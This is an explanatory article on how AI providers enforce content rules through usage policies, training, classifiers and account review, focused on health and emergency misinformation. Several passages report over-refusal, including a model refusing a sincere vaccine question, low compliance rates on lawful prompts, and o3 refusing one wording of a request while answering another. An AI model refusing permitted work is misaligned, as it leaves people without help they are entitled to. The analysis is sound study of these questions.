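# How generative AI products enforce content restrictions through training, filters and escalation

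## What a content restriction is and where a product can enforce it

Generative AI products make text, images, sound or video on request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each product is built on a model, a very large neural network trained on text and other data. The provider is the company that runs the model and sets its rules.

A content restriction is a rule that a product must not produce, or help a user produce, a stated kind of content. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid sexual material involving children and assistance with chemical weapons. Some restrictions also cover misinformation (false or misleading claims) about health or ongoing emergencies. These are harder to apply because they depend on context. While a sexual image of a child is never acceptable, a false sentence about a vaccine can appear in a lie, a novel or a doctor's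 rebuttal.

A provider can enforce a restriction when it trains the model, when a request comes in, when an answer goes out, or days later when someone examines the account. It has different information and different ways to respond at each point.

### Policy, behaviour document and enforcement

When people talk about a chatbot's "guardrails", they often don't distinguish between a policy for users, a document about the model, and the systems that implement either one.

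A usage policy is the published document in which a provider tells users what they may not do with its products. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, effective since 20 November 2026, lists forbidden uses such as fraud, impersonation and weapons development, and states that people who break the rules may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including a person using the Claude app, a business that builds on the model, and that business's customers. Among other things, it forbids all of them to create or spread false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. This rule on users' conduct does not by itself determine what the model will write.

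Providers write a separate document about how the model should behave, and they train the model to follow it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it "describes the model, not the entire product", and that its main readers are people: staff, users, developers and policymakers. Askell and Carlsmith wrote Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, mainly for Claude itself, and Anthropic gives the text a crucial role in training.

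Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI gives several reasons. Its staff usually write the Spec up to three months ahead of what current models do, so training may lag. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new setting. A behaviour document is therefore good evidence of what a provider intends but weaker evidence of what its product does.

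The enforcement machinery is everything that acts on real requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), a filing under the EU law on how online services moderate content, divides it into two parts. "Safety-by-design" is protection that training has built into the model, and "safety by operation" is the filters and account measures that work while people use the product. OpenAI makes a similar division in its *Model Spec* (2025), which it presents as one part of a strategy that also includes usage policies, testing and monitoring.

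The policy, the model and the filters can produce different results for the same request. A model may answer a request that looks harmless but helps the user break the policy. It may also decline a request that the policy allows, an error known as over-refusal. Filters can block innocent conversations too, so Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI says the same about its automated safety notices.

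### Five test requests

The five requests below are invented. The first four concern one false claim, that the measles vaccine makes people infertile.

1. The sincere question: a parent asks whether the claim is true.
2. The persuasive post: a user wants a social media post that asserts the claim as fact, as convincingly as possible.
3. The novel's character: a writer wants a scene in which a woman who believes the claim explains it to her sister.
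4. The 200 versions: a user wants the post rewritten 200 times, each time in the voice of a different person.
5. The dam: a user asks whether the dam above a named town has burst, as people online have been saying for the past hour.

A search for forbidden phrases would not work well, because the words "the measles vaccine makes people infertile" could appear in both a good answer to the parent and a harmful post. The user's purpose matters more than the wording, but users do not always state it. The novelist's scene could serve as the persuasive post if someone cut it out of the novel and put it online.

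Writing the 200 versions in different people's voices does separate harm, because it makes one person's view look like many people's. Anthropic has a separate rule against fake personas that mislead others about how widely people hold a view. The dam rumour is difficult because the model may have no way to check it. Perhaps nobody outside the valley yet knows whether the dam has burst. The model finished its training before the rumour began, so it can't check the rumour unless the product lets it search the web, and even then it may find only the rumour.

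### One request, from login to later review

Suppose a user of a chat app asks for the persuasive post. Products differ in detail, and some run several checks at once, but the request passes through roughly the following points.

Enforcement begins with the account. Before the message arrives, the product already has some record of the account's age, past use and any earlier sanctions. ChatGPT also estimates the user's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the product and how long the account has existed. If it predicts that a user is under 18, the account moves to a version with extra safeguards. An adult moved there by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI concedes that the prediction is imperfect, and its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says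 that doubtful cases default to the under-18 version. This check probably changes little for the vaccine post, because the teenage safeguards OpenAI lists cover graphic violence, risky challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme ideals of beauty or dieting, but not false health claims in general.

The operator's instructions are the next place to enforce a restriction. An operator is a business that builds its own product on a provider's model, and it normally steers the model with a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's words. In ChatGPT or the Claude app, the provider writes this text itself. Whoever writes the system prompt knows what the product is for, but not what any particular user will ask. A bank can confine its assistant to banking, and the assistant would then turn down the vaccine post as off topic. As Askell and Carlsmith set out,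 operators may give Claude another name and personality or keep it to certain tasks, but may not have it give users false information that could deceive them or endanger their health. An anti-vaccine group would not be allowed to instruct a Claude-based helpline to tell callers that the vaccine causes infertility.

Then a filter may examine the prompt. Most such filters are classifiers, separate models that score a prompt or an answer for a forbidden category. Anthropic compares a classifier to the labeller behind an email spam filter. The product acts when the score passes a set threshold, for example by blocking everything above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter produces a false positive if it flags the parent's sincere question, which the rules permit, and a false negative if it lets the persuasive post through. A lower threshold would catch more such posts but also flag more questions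 like the parent's.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching alongside classifiers. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it is of little use against a vaccine post that the model has not yet written.

A prompt filter can handle a flagged message in several ways. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, ChatGPT typically warns the user or blocks the response, and may stop the user from sharing the chat. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a less visible option, in which the system adds instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects, say, an attempt to write spam. Claude still answers, but under stricter instructions. The system stops Claude from responding at all only in a narrow set of cases.

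A filter can also take a user's earlier behavior into account, so two people who send the same message may get different treatment. Anthropic reserves the right, in *Our Approach to User Safety*, to temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules. For some of its models, OpenAI may respond to a series of risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity by checking every request from that account for a while, whatever the subject.

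If the prompt isn't blocked, the model decides how to respond. It has little information beyond the conversation so far, the system prompt and anything supplied by features such as memory. OpenAI notes that a model rarely has details of the user's full situation or intent, how the answer will be used, or what safeguards exist outside the model. Claude, too, typically cannot verify who it is talking to. The model can comply, refuse all or part of the request, or give a safe completion, which helps as much as the rules allow and leaves out the harmful part. For the persuasive post, that might be a post about fertility worries that reports what the evidence shows.

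Under both behaviour documents, the case against writing the false post has to rest on the harm it may do to its readers. OpenAI divides the rules in its Spec into hard rules, which no user or developer can lift, and defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risk, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority among instructions. Truthfulness is a default, which a user can override by asking explicitly. A request for a false post is explicit, so its falsehood alone does not bring it under a hard rule. Askell and Carlsmith argue that Claude does not lie when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, since both sides know that the essay is not Claude's own testimony. Whether Claude should write one depends on how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be, and on how much Claude's help adds to what anyone could already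 find. The novelist's scene has creative value to weigh against the harm, though they warn that some people use fiction as a shield.

A second filter can check what the model has written, which the prompt filter did not have. For example, a parent's clumsy question may look like propaganda, while the answer plainly rejects the claim. Chatbots usually display an answer word by word as the model produces it, so a filter that runs during the display can cut the answer off only after part of it has appeared. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, in the version for developers the company may instead hold back the whole display until a check has finished, and the user receives nothing if the check fails.

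Later review draws on the most context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, explains that this context matters because one message may seem harmless even when a pattern within or across conversations does not. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer examination (escalation) or find a violation, in which case the user can lose the account.

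Later review can help catch a user who requests the 200 versions in separate chats, so that each chat looks like a request for a single post. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation against some misuse of this sort. The system summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. Anthropic says the method can reveal automated influence operations, although it describes using it only for cyber misuse and for the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. If the user spreads the work over several accounts, the provider must also keep the data long enough to connect them. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), Anthropic gives this as its reason for introducing 30-day storage with its model Fable 5. Because later review happens after the model has answered, the posts may already be online when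 a reviewer opens the file.

### Why a business may get only some of the layers

Many people use a model through another company's product. That company, the operator, has software that sends requests to the model through a developer interface (API) and shows the answers in the operator's own app or website. The model's training still applies there, but the filters and escalation steps may not.

The account check weakens first, because the provider knows the operator but not the person typing. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises operators to make users register and to send a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stands for one user, with each request. OpenAI does not require the code, and Anthropic has also left the choice to operators. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, however, an operator that sends no codes risks losing access for its entire organisation if OpenAI suspects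 cyber misuse and cannot single out the user.

Operators also choose some of the filters. OpenAI offers them a free moderation tool and suggests human review and a channel for complaints, but operators have to build these in. Anthropic has offered extra prompt filters to API customers who ask for them. Providers also run some checks of their own on API traffic. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. Its current blocks on individual users are for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so a post about vaccines and infertility is not an obvious target.

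Later review depends on stored conversations, which some businesses cannot let a provider keep. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle material that only certain people may lawfully see, so they may arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of the exchange. To compensate, OpenAI adds blocks on single requests to its cybersecurity checks for these customers. Anthropic has designed an arrangement in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems look for serious misuse, and any flags go to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees.

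There are also reasons for the model itself to behave differently in the two settings. Askell and Carlsmith ask for more care in consumer products than in the bare API, because vulnerable people are more likely to be using them. A developer at a fact-checking company might well need 200 false posts in different voices to test whether the company's software can detect them. A propagandist could send the provider the same request, and only the operator would know who had sent it.

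## Which content is forbidden, and what counts as health or crisis misinformation

A fact-checking company and a propagandist would send the same request, and whether either breaks a rule depends on the wording of the provider's usage policy. That wording varies considerably among the largest American providers. Anthropic bans false health information outright. Google bans some of it, if the user means to deceive. OpenAI and xAI have no clause on health misinformation, and Meta's 2025 terms banned misinformation in general without defining it. None of the five singles out false claims about emergencies.

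### How five companies word their rules

Anthropic's rule, headed "Do Not Create or Spread Disinformation", forbids users to create or disseminate "false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists this version as in force since 12 November 2026. Although "disinformation" usually implies intent, a user can break this rule without intending to deceive anyone.

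Another item in the same list bans "deceptive or misleading information" about people, organisations, laws and events. This is the closest Anthropic comes to a rule on emergencies, since an emergency such as a burst dam is an event. The mention of events is fairly new. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025), a study for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reproduced an earlier version of the list without it.

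Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids misleading claims about "harmful health practices", but only when the user makes them "in order to deceive". "Harmful health practices" clearly covers drinking bleach, so it fits a post that recommends it. It fits a post that discourages vaccination less well, because vaccination is beneficial. Google would have to argue that going unvaccinated is the harmful practice.

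OpenAI's current policy does not mention misinformation, false health claims or emergencies. The nearest rule bans using its services to "manipulate or deceive people", followed by a list that includes deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI's guidance for a product that carries out tasks for users, says they may not "mislead others". Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, who collected companies' terms in May and June 2025, listed OpenAI among those that prohibited misinformation or disinformation without defining it, but neither word appears in the current policy.

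xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) tells users "don't mislead" and forbids deceptive impersonation. It also forbids "materially misrepresenting" documents, identities, credentials, evidence "or other information". Those last words could cover almost any false claim, but they come at the end of a list about forgery, so a narrower reading seems more likely.

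Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's terms for its AI products prohibited misinformation or disinformation without further detail. Čejková found in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI-Generated Misinformation* that Meta's separate rules for posts on its social networks have also not defined either term in any version since 2023.

| Company | False health claims | False claims in emergencies | Must the user intend to deceive? |
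|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned, together with false medical and scientific claims | Not named, but a rule on "events" would apply | No, for health claims |
| Google | Banned if they concern "harmful health practices" | Not named | Yes |
| OpenAI | No clause, only a general ban on deceit | Not named | Yes, in effect |
| xAI (SpaceXSI) | No clause, only "don't mislead" | Not named | Unclear |
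| Meta, mid-2025 | General ban on misinformation or disinformation | Not named | Not stated |

Lawmakers pay more attention to emergencies than these companies do. Enarsson observes in *Countering 'Lawful but Awful' Disinformation Online* that EU rules rarely define disinformation precisely but treat it as especially serious when it concerns elections, political advertising or crises. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) recommends that social media and search platforms' disclosure rules for AI-made content cover subjects including "accidents, disasters and emergencies", violent unrest, war, and the risks of particular health treatments. A provider could easily name emergencies in a similar list in its usage policy, which would warn users and give the staff who build filters a category to look for.

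### Misinformation, disinformation and the model's own errors

People can spread misinformation sincerely, but disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. For example, a mother who shares a false claim about infertility because she fears for her daughter is spreading misinformation, while an identical post by a supplement seller who made up the claim to win customers is disinformation. Crisis misinformation is a false claim about an ongoing emergency, such as a war, attack, disaster or epidemic.

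By these definitions, Anthropic's health rule prohibits misinformation, while Google's prohibits disinformation. OpenAI's ban on deceit also seems to require intent. If the frightened mother asked a chatbot to write her post, she would break Anthropic's rule but probably not Google's or OpenAI's.

A model can also make a factual error that nobody asked for. Suppose the parent in the first test request asks whether the vaccine causes infertility, and the chatbot wrongly says it does. She has broken no rule, because she was trying to find out the truth. If she believes the answer and repeats it to her friends, she spreads misinformation that began as a model error.

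A ban on users' conduct cannot prevent this. It may deter some people from asking for false posts, and it gives the provider grounds to act against those who do, but it does not make the model's answers more accurate. That requires better training, access to reliable sources and testing.

Providers have some separate rules for errors. Anthropic asks people to report inaccurate answers. If a business uses Claude to recommend a treatment for a particular patient, Anthropic also requires it to have a qualified person review the recommendation first and to tell the patient that AI produced it. OpenAI forbids businesses to offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. These rules would not help the parent much, because her question about the vaccine is general and Anthropic exempts general information, such as an explanation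 of how a treatment works.

*Terms of (dis)service* (2025), EU DisinfoLab's comparison of 11 chatbots, found that most make users responsible for fact-checking. That is reasonable for a journalist with time and sources, but less so for the parent, who is asking the chatbot because she doesn't know whom to believe.

### Why false claims are harder to identify than abuse images

Child sexual abuse material contrasts most clearly with misinformation because nobody has to decide whether an abuse image is accurate. Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors also covers fiction and roleplay. Hash-matching can automatically recognise copies of a known image, but it misses new images, including AI-generated ones. A classifier has to look for those, but the kind of content it looks for doesn't change.

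Medical consensus on a health claim can change. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes many of them. A filter built from the medical textbooks of 1980 would have flagged their work as false. Other questions remain open for years. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, for instance, treated the claim that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory as a matter of active debate.

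Context matters too, since a doctor's rebuttal has to repeat the false claim. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes that content rules generally apply to requests to generate the forbidden material. Asking a model to assess such material is usually allowed. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks.)

Google's rule depends on whether the user intends to deceive, which no filter can observe directly, though reviewers can sometimes infer it from a pattern of requests. Anthropic avoids this problem by leaving intent out of its health rule, but the rule then also covers people who are sincerely mistaken.

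Denying the dam rumour can be as dangerous as a false alarm, because residents who wrongly believe that the dam is intact may stay in their homes. In an emergency, the facts may not be known yet, so a ban on false information is hard to apply. A ban on misleading information works better, because a post that presents an unconfirmed report as fact misleads readers even if the report later proves true. An honest writer would say where the report came from and that nobody has confirmed it.

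### Satire, fiction, scientific dissent and debunking

Read literally, Anthropic's health rule covers a spoof article announcing that the measles vaccine makes people allergic to Mondays, because the article is false and concerns health. Anthropic permits "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" in its rule on impersonation, but nothing extends that exception to the health rule. A sensible reviewer would allow the spoof because it misleads nobody, but the text alone doesn't guarantee that.

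The novelist's scene has the same problem, because a character makes a false claim about a vaccine, though no reader should take it as medical advice. Both writers have a stronger case under Google's rule, which applies only when there is intent to deceive. Google may also make exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary or scientific work.

Scientific dissent is harder, because the dissenter wants readers to believe the claim. Suppose a researcher asks for help with a paper arguing that a standard treatment does not work. If she is wrong, she may break Anthropic's rule in good faith. One way to handle such cases is to look at how the paper presents its evidence. A paper that gives its data and acknowledges contrary studies need not mislead anyone, even if its conclusion is wrong. A social media post that cites one small study and leaves out the rest would be misleading.

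Debunking is unlikely to breach any of these policies, because a rebuttal leaves its reader better informed. The rules are less clear when a debunker needs realistic false posts, as the fact-checking company does to test its software. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025, and found that they create uncertainty for legitimate work in fields such as security research, psychology and computational social science. Google's exception for scientific work might cover the fact-checking company, and OpenAI can approve exceptions for specific partners. Anthropic names programmes that let cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards, but names no equivalent for people who study misinformation.

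The five test requests come out as follows.

1. The sincere question breaks no company's rule. The risk here is that the model gets the answer wrong.
2. The persuasive post breaks Anthropic's rule. It also falls under the plain meaning of Meta's 2025 ban. Under OpenAI's policy it depends on whether the user knows that the claim is false, and under Google's also on whether the claim concerns a harmful health practice. At xAI it depends on how widely the company reads "don't mislead".
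3. The novel's character is acceptable in substance everywhere, although Anthropic's health rule does not say so.
4. The 200 versions are a problem at most of the companies if the user plans to post them as the work of 200 people. Anthropic forbids fake personas, OpenAI forbids deceit and impersonation, and xAI forbids creating fake accounts to mislead others. The deception concerns who is speaking, so the company can act without deciding any medical question. It can also act if the user sincerely believes the claim.
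5. The question about the dam is also permitted. If the user instead asked for a post declaring that the dam had burst, before anyone knew, Anthropic's rule on misleading information about events would be the most relevant.

### What surveys of the policies have found

More providers used to mention misinformation in their policies. Klyman collected the acceptable use policies that 30 developers had in April 2024 and sorted their bans into 127 categories. Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, tied with harassment and abuse as the most common kind of forbidden content. Only 21 explicitly mentioned child harm or child sexual abuse material, and 8 restricted medical advice.

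Klyman suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The figures are weak evidence for this because all 30 policies forbid unlawful content, which already covers child sexual abuse material in most places. Much misinformation is lawful, so a company that wants to forbid it has to mention it.

The policies also differed in what they forbade. AI21 Labs and Inflection banned all misinformation, while the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, banned only verifiable disinformation meant to cause harm. Two companies could therefore both count toward the total of 26 but treat the frightened mother differently.

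Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) draws on a 2023 transparency index of ten leading developers. All ten published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, found similar problems a year later. Its comparison, written by Sessa, covered 11 text chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-2, taken from a selection by the news-rating company NewsGuard. Sessa recorded each chatbot's public terms on misinformation and related conduct such as scams, how the company moderated content, how users could report it, and the consequences for people who broke the rules.

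EU DisinfoLab found that some companies' terms did not mention misinformation, and those that did rarely defined it. The strictest prohibitions generally concerned hate speech. The terms described users' obligations in more detail than the companies' own, and companies put more effort into channels for reporting security flaws than into those for reporting bad content. The comparison relies on public documents, so a company that failed to explain its practice may still have had one.

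Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined both policies and behaviour at eight companies: the five above plus Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All but xAI had some provision on disinformation. Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek explained at least broadly what they meant by the term, and Anthropic gave the most detail. None of the seven explained what harm justified its whole ban. Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI referred to particular interests, such as health or elections, but these covered only part of what they restricted.

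The team also sent each company's model the same 64 lawful but controversial prompts between August and September 2025. It asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 of them and for a Facebook post in the other 40. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered every request for arguments, but Claude wrote only 58 per cent of the posts and GPT-5 wrote 68 per cent. xAI's Grok 4 complied with every request.

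Policy wording predicted these results poorly. Meta banned misinformation, yet its Llama 4 wrote 93 per cent of the posts. The test was limited, however, because the team sent each prompt only once and only in English, and many prompts concerned political opinions, such as who bears responsibility for a war. The results show how readily a model will argue a contested position, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a plainly false health claim.

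### Should these bans meet human-rights standards?

If most policies do not define misinformation or explain the harm they are meant to prevent, companies need some standard for writing better ones. Calvet-Bademunt proposes international human-rights law in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* (2026). With the legal detail that he and his colleagues gave in their 2025 study, the argument runs like this:

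1. Usage policies are a form of private control over speech. They affect what people can seek, receive and pass on through widely used products.
2. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. In principle this includes false information. The UN committee that interprets the treaty rejects general bans on mistaken opinions or on incorrect interpretations of past events.
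3. A restriction on this freedom has to pass several tests. Legality requires a rule clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and for a company a detailed public policy can serve as the rule. The rule needs a legitimate aim, namely the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Necessity requires the least intrusive measure that achieves the aim. Proportionality requires that the cost to expression be in keeping with the interest the rule protects.
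4. Businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights, as the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out, so these tests are a suitable standard for their policies.
5. Existing policies fall short. A comparison of eight leading providers' policies as of 21 January 2026 found vague prohibitions, poorly specified harms and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives.

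Calvet-Bademunt concludes that providers should align their rules with Article 19 and offers criteria that machine-learning teams could check when drafting rules and enforcement guidance.

Anthropic's current health rule illustrates what the tests would change. On legality, the rule names its subject but does not specify who decides what is false or how settled the evidence must be. Protecting public health is clearly a legitimate aim for a ban on false vaccine claims, but the rule covers all "science issues", including false statements about the age of a fossil, which are unlikely to hurt anyone. On necessity, Claude can often respond to a request for a false post with an accurate one on the same subject, so the company may not need to punish the user. Proportionality would require treating a schoolchild's mistake about fossils differently from a campaign that persuades parents not to vaccinate.

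A rule written to pass the tests might forbid users from presenting a false or unconfirmed claim about a treatment, vaccine or emergency as fact to people who could be harmed by believing it. That would cover the persuasive post and a false alarm about the dam, but not the novel, the spoof or the fossil.

These tests do not bind private companies, because the treaty places its duties on governments. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept this, and add that it is uncertain how far the standards should apply to chatbots, whose conversations are not public. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, rights groups, investors and academics, quotes UN guidance that restrictions on websites and search engines must be compatible with Article 19, but its policy brief is about government interventions. In practice, if a chatbot declines to write the vaccine post, the user can still write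 it without help, whereas a state that bans the post can punish the author.

This objection shows that the treaty does not legally require companies to meet the tests, but companies may still choose to follow them, and the objection gives no reason to think the tests are a bad guide. The 2025 study says that Google, Meta and Anthropic have explicitly committed themselves to human-rights standards, though for Anthropic it cites the 2023 version of Claude's constitution. Critics can hold those three companies to their own statements, but can only recommend the tests to OpenAI and xAI.

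Another objection is that vague rules leave room for judgement. Klyman points out that general bans, such as those on unlawful content, can cover risks nobody has listed and can adapt as laws and company procedures change. This helps in an emergency, since a list of forbidden claims written last year could not include a rumour that began an hour ago. But a rule can specify the harm without listing every claim. A ban on "unconfirmed reports presented as fact that could lead people into danger" would cover the dam, an earthquake or a chemical leak, and would still leave a reviewer to judge what counts as confirmed.

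Vague rules harm users because, as Klyman also notes, developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely explain how they enforce it. The harm depends on how the company uses this discretion. If a model declines one request after a doubtful judgement, the user can rephrase it or use another product. A user who loses an account under a rule that does not define "misleading" has a stronger complaint, because she could not have known where the limit was.

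Most of the evidence that policies fail these tests comes from The Future of Free Speech, which produced the 2024 and 2025 studies. Its stated mission is to promote free expression, and Calvet-Bademunt is a senior research fellow there. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a global review of misinformation regulation, cites the 2024 study on this point and does not test the policies itself. The organisation's scoring also favours companies with fewer rules. In 2025 xAI, which had no provision on hate speech or disinformation, received 11 of 16 points for its terms and policies, and Anthropic came next with 7. A public-health body might score the same documents on whether they give the company clear grounds to stop a campaign against a vaccine, and xAI would then do much worse.

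## Refusals and safer answers trained into the model

A provider can rewrite its usage policy without changing how its model answers. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely each possible next word is. Training changes the weights a little at a time to make some answers more likely and others less likely. Developers can't add a rule directly to the weights as they would add a line to a program.

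### From a written rule to a trained habit

A model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. At this stage, it might well write the persuasive post about the measles vaccine if a user asked for it, because the collection contains many such posts. Providers then typically change the model's behaviour in four steps.

1. Example answers. People or another model write good answers to a range of requests, following the provider's rules. For the vaccine post, a good answer might explain that the claim is false and offer an accurate post about fertility worries. The provider trains the model to reproduce such answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.
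2. Comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person or an AI model picks the better one under written instructions.
3. A reward model. The provider trains a separate model to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. In the standard method, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If a polite refusal scores 2 and the false post scores 1, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the refusal is about 73 per cent.
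4. Reinforcement learning. The main model answers a large number of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

When the judges are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model learns from the judges' choices, including their mistakes, and never has to be given the rule. If the judges often prefer a cautious refusal to a correct answer about vaccines, the reward model will score caution too highly, and the parent who sincerely asks about infertility may get a refusal.

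### Bringing the written rules into training

The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reviews several attempts to give written rules a more direct role.

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a training method that reduced the need for people to read and judge large numbers of harmful answers. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. An AI model also compared pairs of answers under the same principles, and Anthropic used its choices to train the reward model.

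OpenAI followed in 2024 with rule-based rewards, a method that splits a policy into small statements that a model can check one at a time, such as whether an answer declines the request or lectures the user. If a model declined the vaccine post request but accused the user of lying, its answer could earn credit for declining and lose some for the accusation.

In late 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which it used for its models o1 and o3. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Yuan and colleagues explain how the example stage works:

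1. The researchers attach the policy for the relevant subject, such as privacy, to a request and instruct a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A second model, which can also read the policy, discards the examples with unsafe answers.
4. The researchers take the policy text out of the request, and train the model on the original request, the reasoning and the answer.

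The model thereby learns to apply a policy that is no longer in front of it. Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour.

### Why refusals depended on wording

With deliberative alignment, the model still had to choose between complying and refusing, based largely on what the request suggested about the user's intent. In *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI gives the example of a user asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a Fourth of July show or building explosives, and OpenAI calls such requests dual-use.

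Yuan and colleagues asked o3 in two different ways for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but replied only that it could not help when the question began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". The full answer would have been equally useful to a bomb-maker in both cases.

Intent is just as hard to judge in a request for a vaccine post, because a frightened mother and a supplement seller might use the same words.

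### Safe completion

OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. It keeps deliberative alignment's training on examples, but teaches the model to give the most helpful answer the policy allows rather than decide whether to answer or refuse.

The examples teach three kinds of response. If a request is harmless, the model answers directly. If the policy restricts a subject without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail. If the model cannot safely fulfil any part of the request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. In one training example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with earbuds. The model identifies this in its reasoning as a request for help with theft, then declines and recommends saving up for the earbuds.

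The larger change comes in reinforcement learning, where two reward models score each answer. The safety score, s, is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it violates the policy severely or definitely, and somewhere in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The reward, r, is the product of the two:

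r = h × s

Suppose a user asks for something that would be dangerous in full detail. With invented scores, three possible answers come out like this:

| Answer | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous full answer | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bounded answer, without the dangerous detail | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the training added the scores instead of multiplying them, the dangerous answer would still get 1.0 for helpfulness, and multiplying removes that credit. The bare refusal scores lower than the bounded answer, so the training favours the bounded answer.

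The formula is more lenient towards small violations. An answer with a safety score of 0.8 and full helpfulness would earn 0.8, more than the fully compliant bounded answer. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but multiplying the scores allows some trade between safety and helpfulness. The extent of that trade depends on how much the safety model lowers the score for minor breaches.

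OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old version led the model to refuse users who sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to seeking them. The new test is whether an answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", that is, materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' tactics with a broad overview of commonly known methods. But if a user makes a harmful intent plain, for example by saying they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give to others.

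In April 2026, OpenAI described a similar approach to violence. It trains its models to refuse requests for tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to discuss neutral historical or factual questions without operational detail.

Misinformation fits this scheme less well. A general answer about bomb-making can leave out the dangerous details, but a vaguer version of the persuasive post would still mislead people because the danger lies in its main claim, that the vaccine harms fertility. The model has to decline or replace the claim, perhaps with a post that acknowledges the worry and reports the evidence. The dam question is easier because the model can say that it cannot confirm the report, point to the emergency services, and advise people below the dam to move to higher ground if in doubt.

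Safe completion also needs a policy to score answers against. If no policy treats false health claims as a violation, a persuasive post that makes them gets a safety score of 1, and training rewards the model for writing it well.

### What OpenAI measured

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many ways besides safety training, so part of any improvement may come from GPT-5 being more capable.

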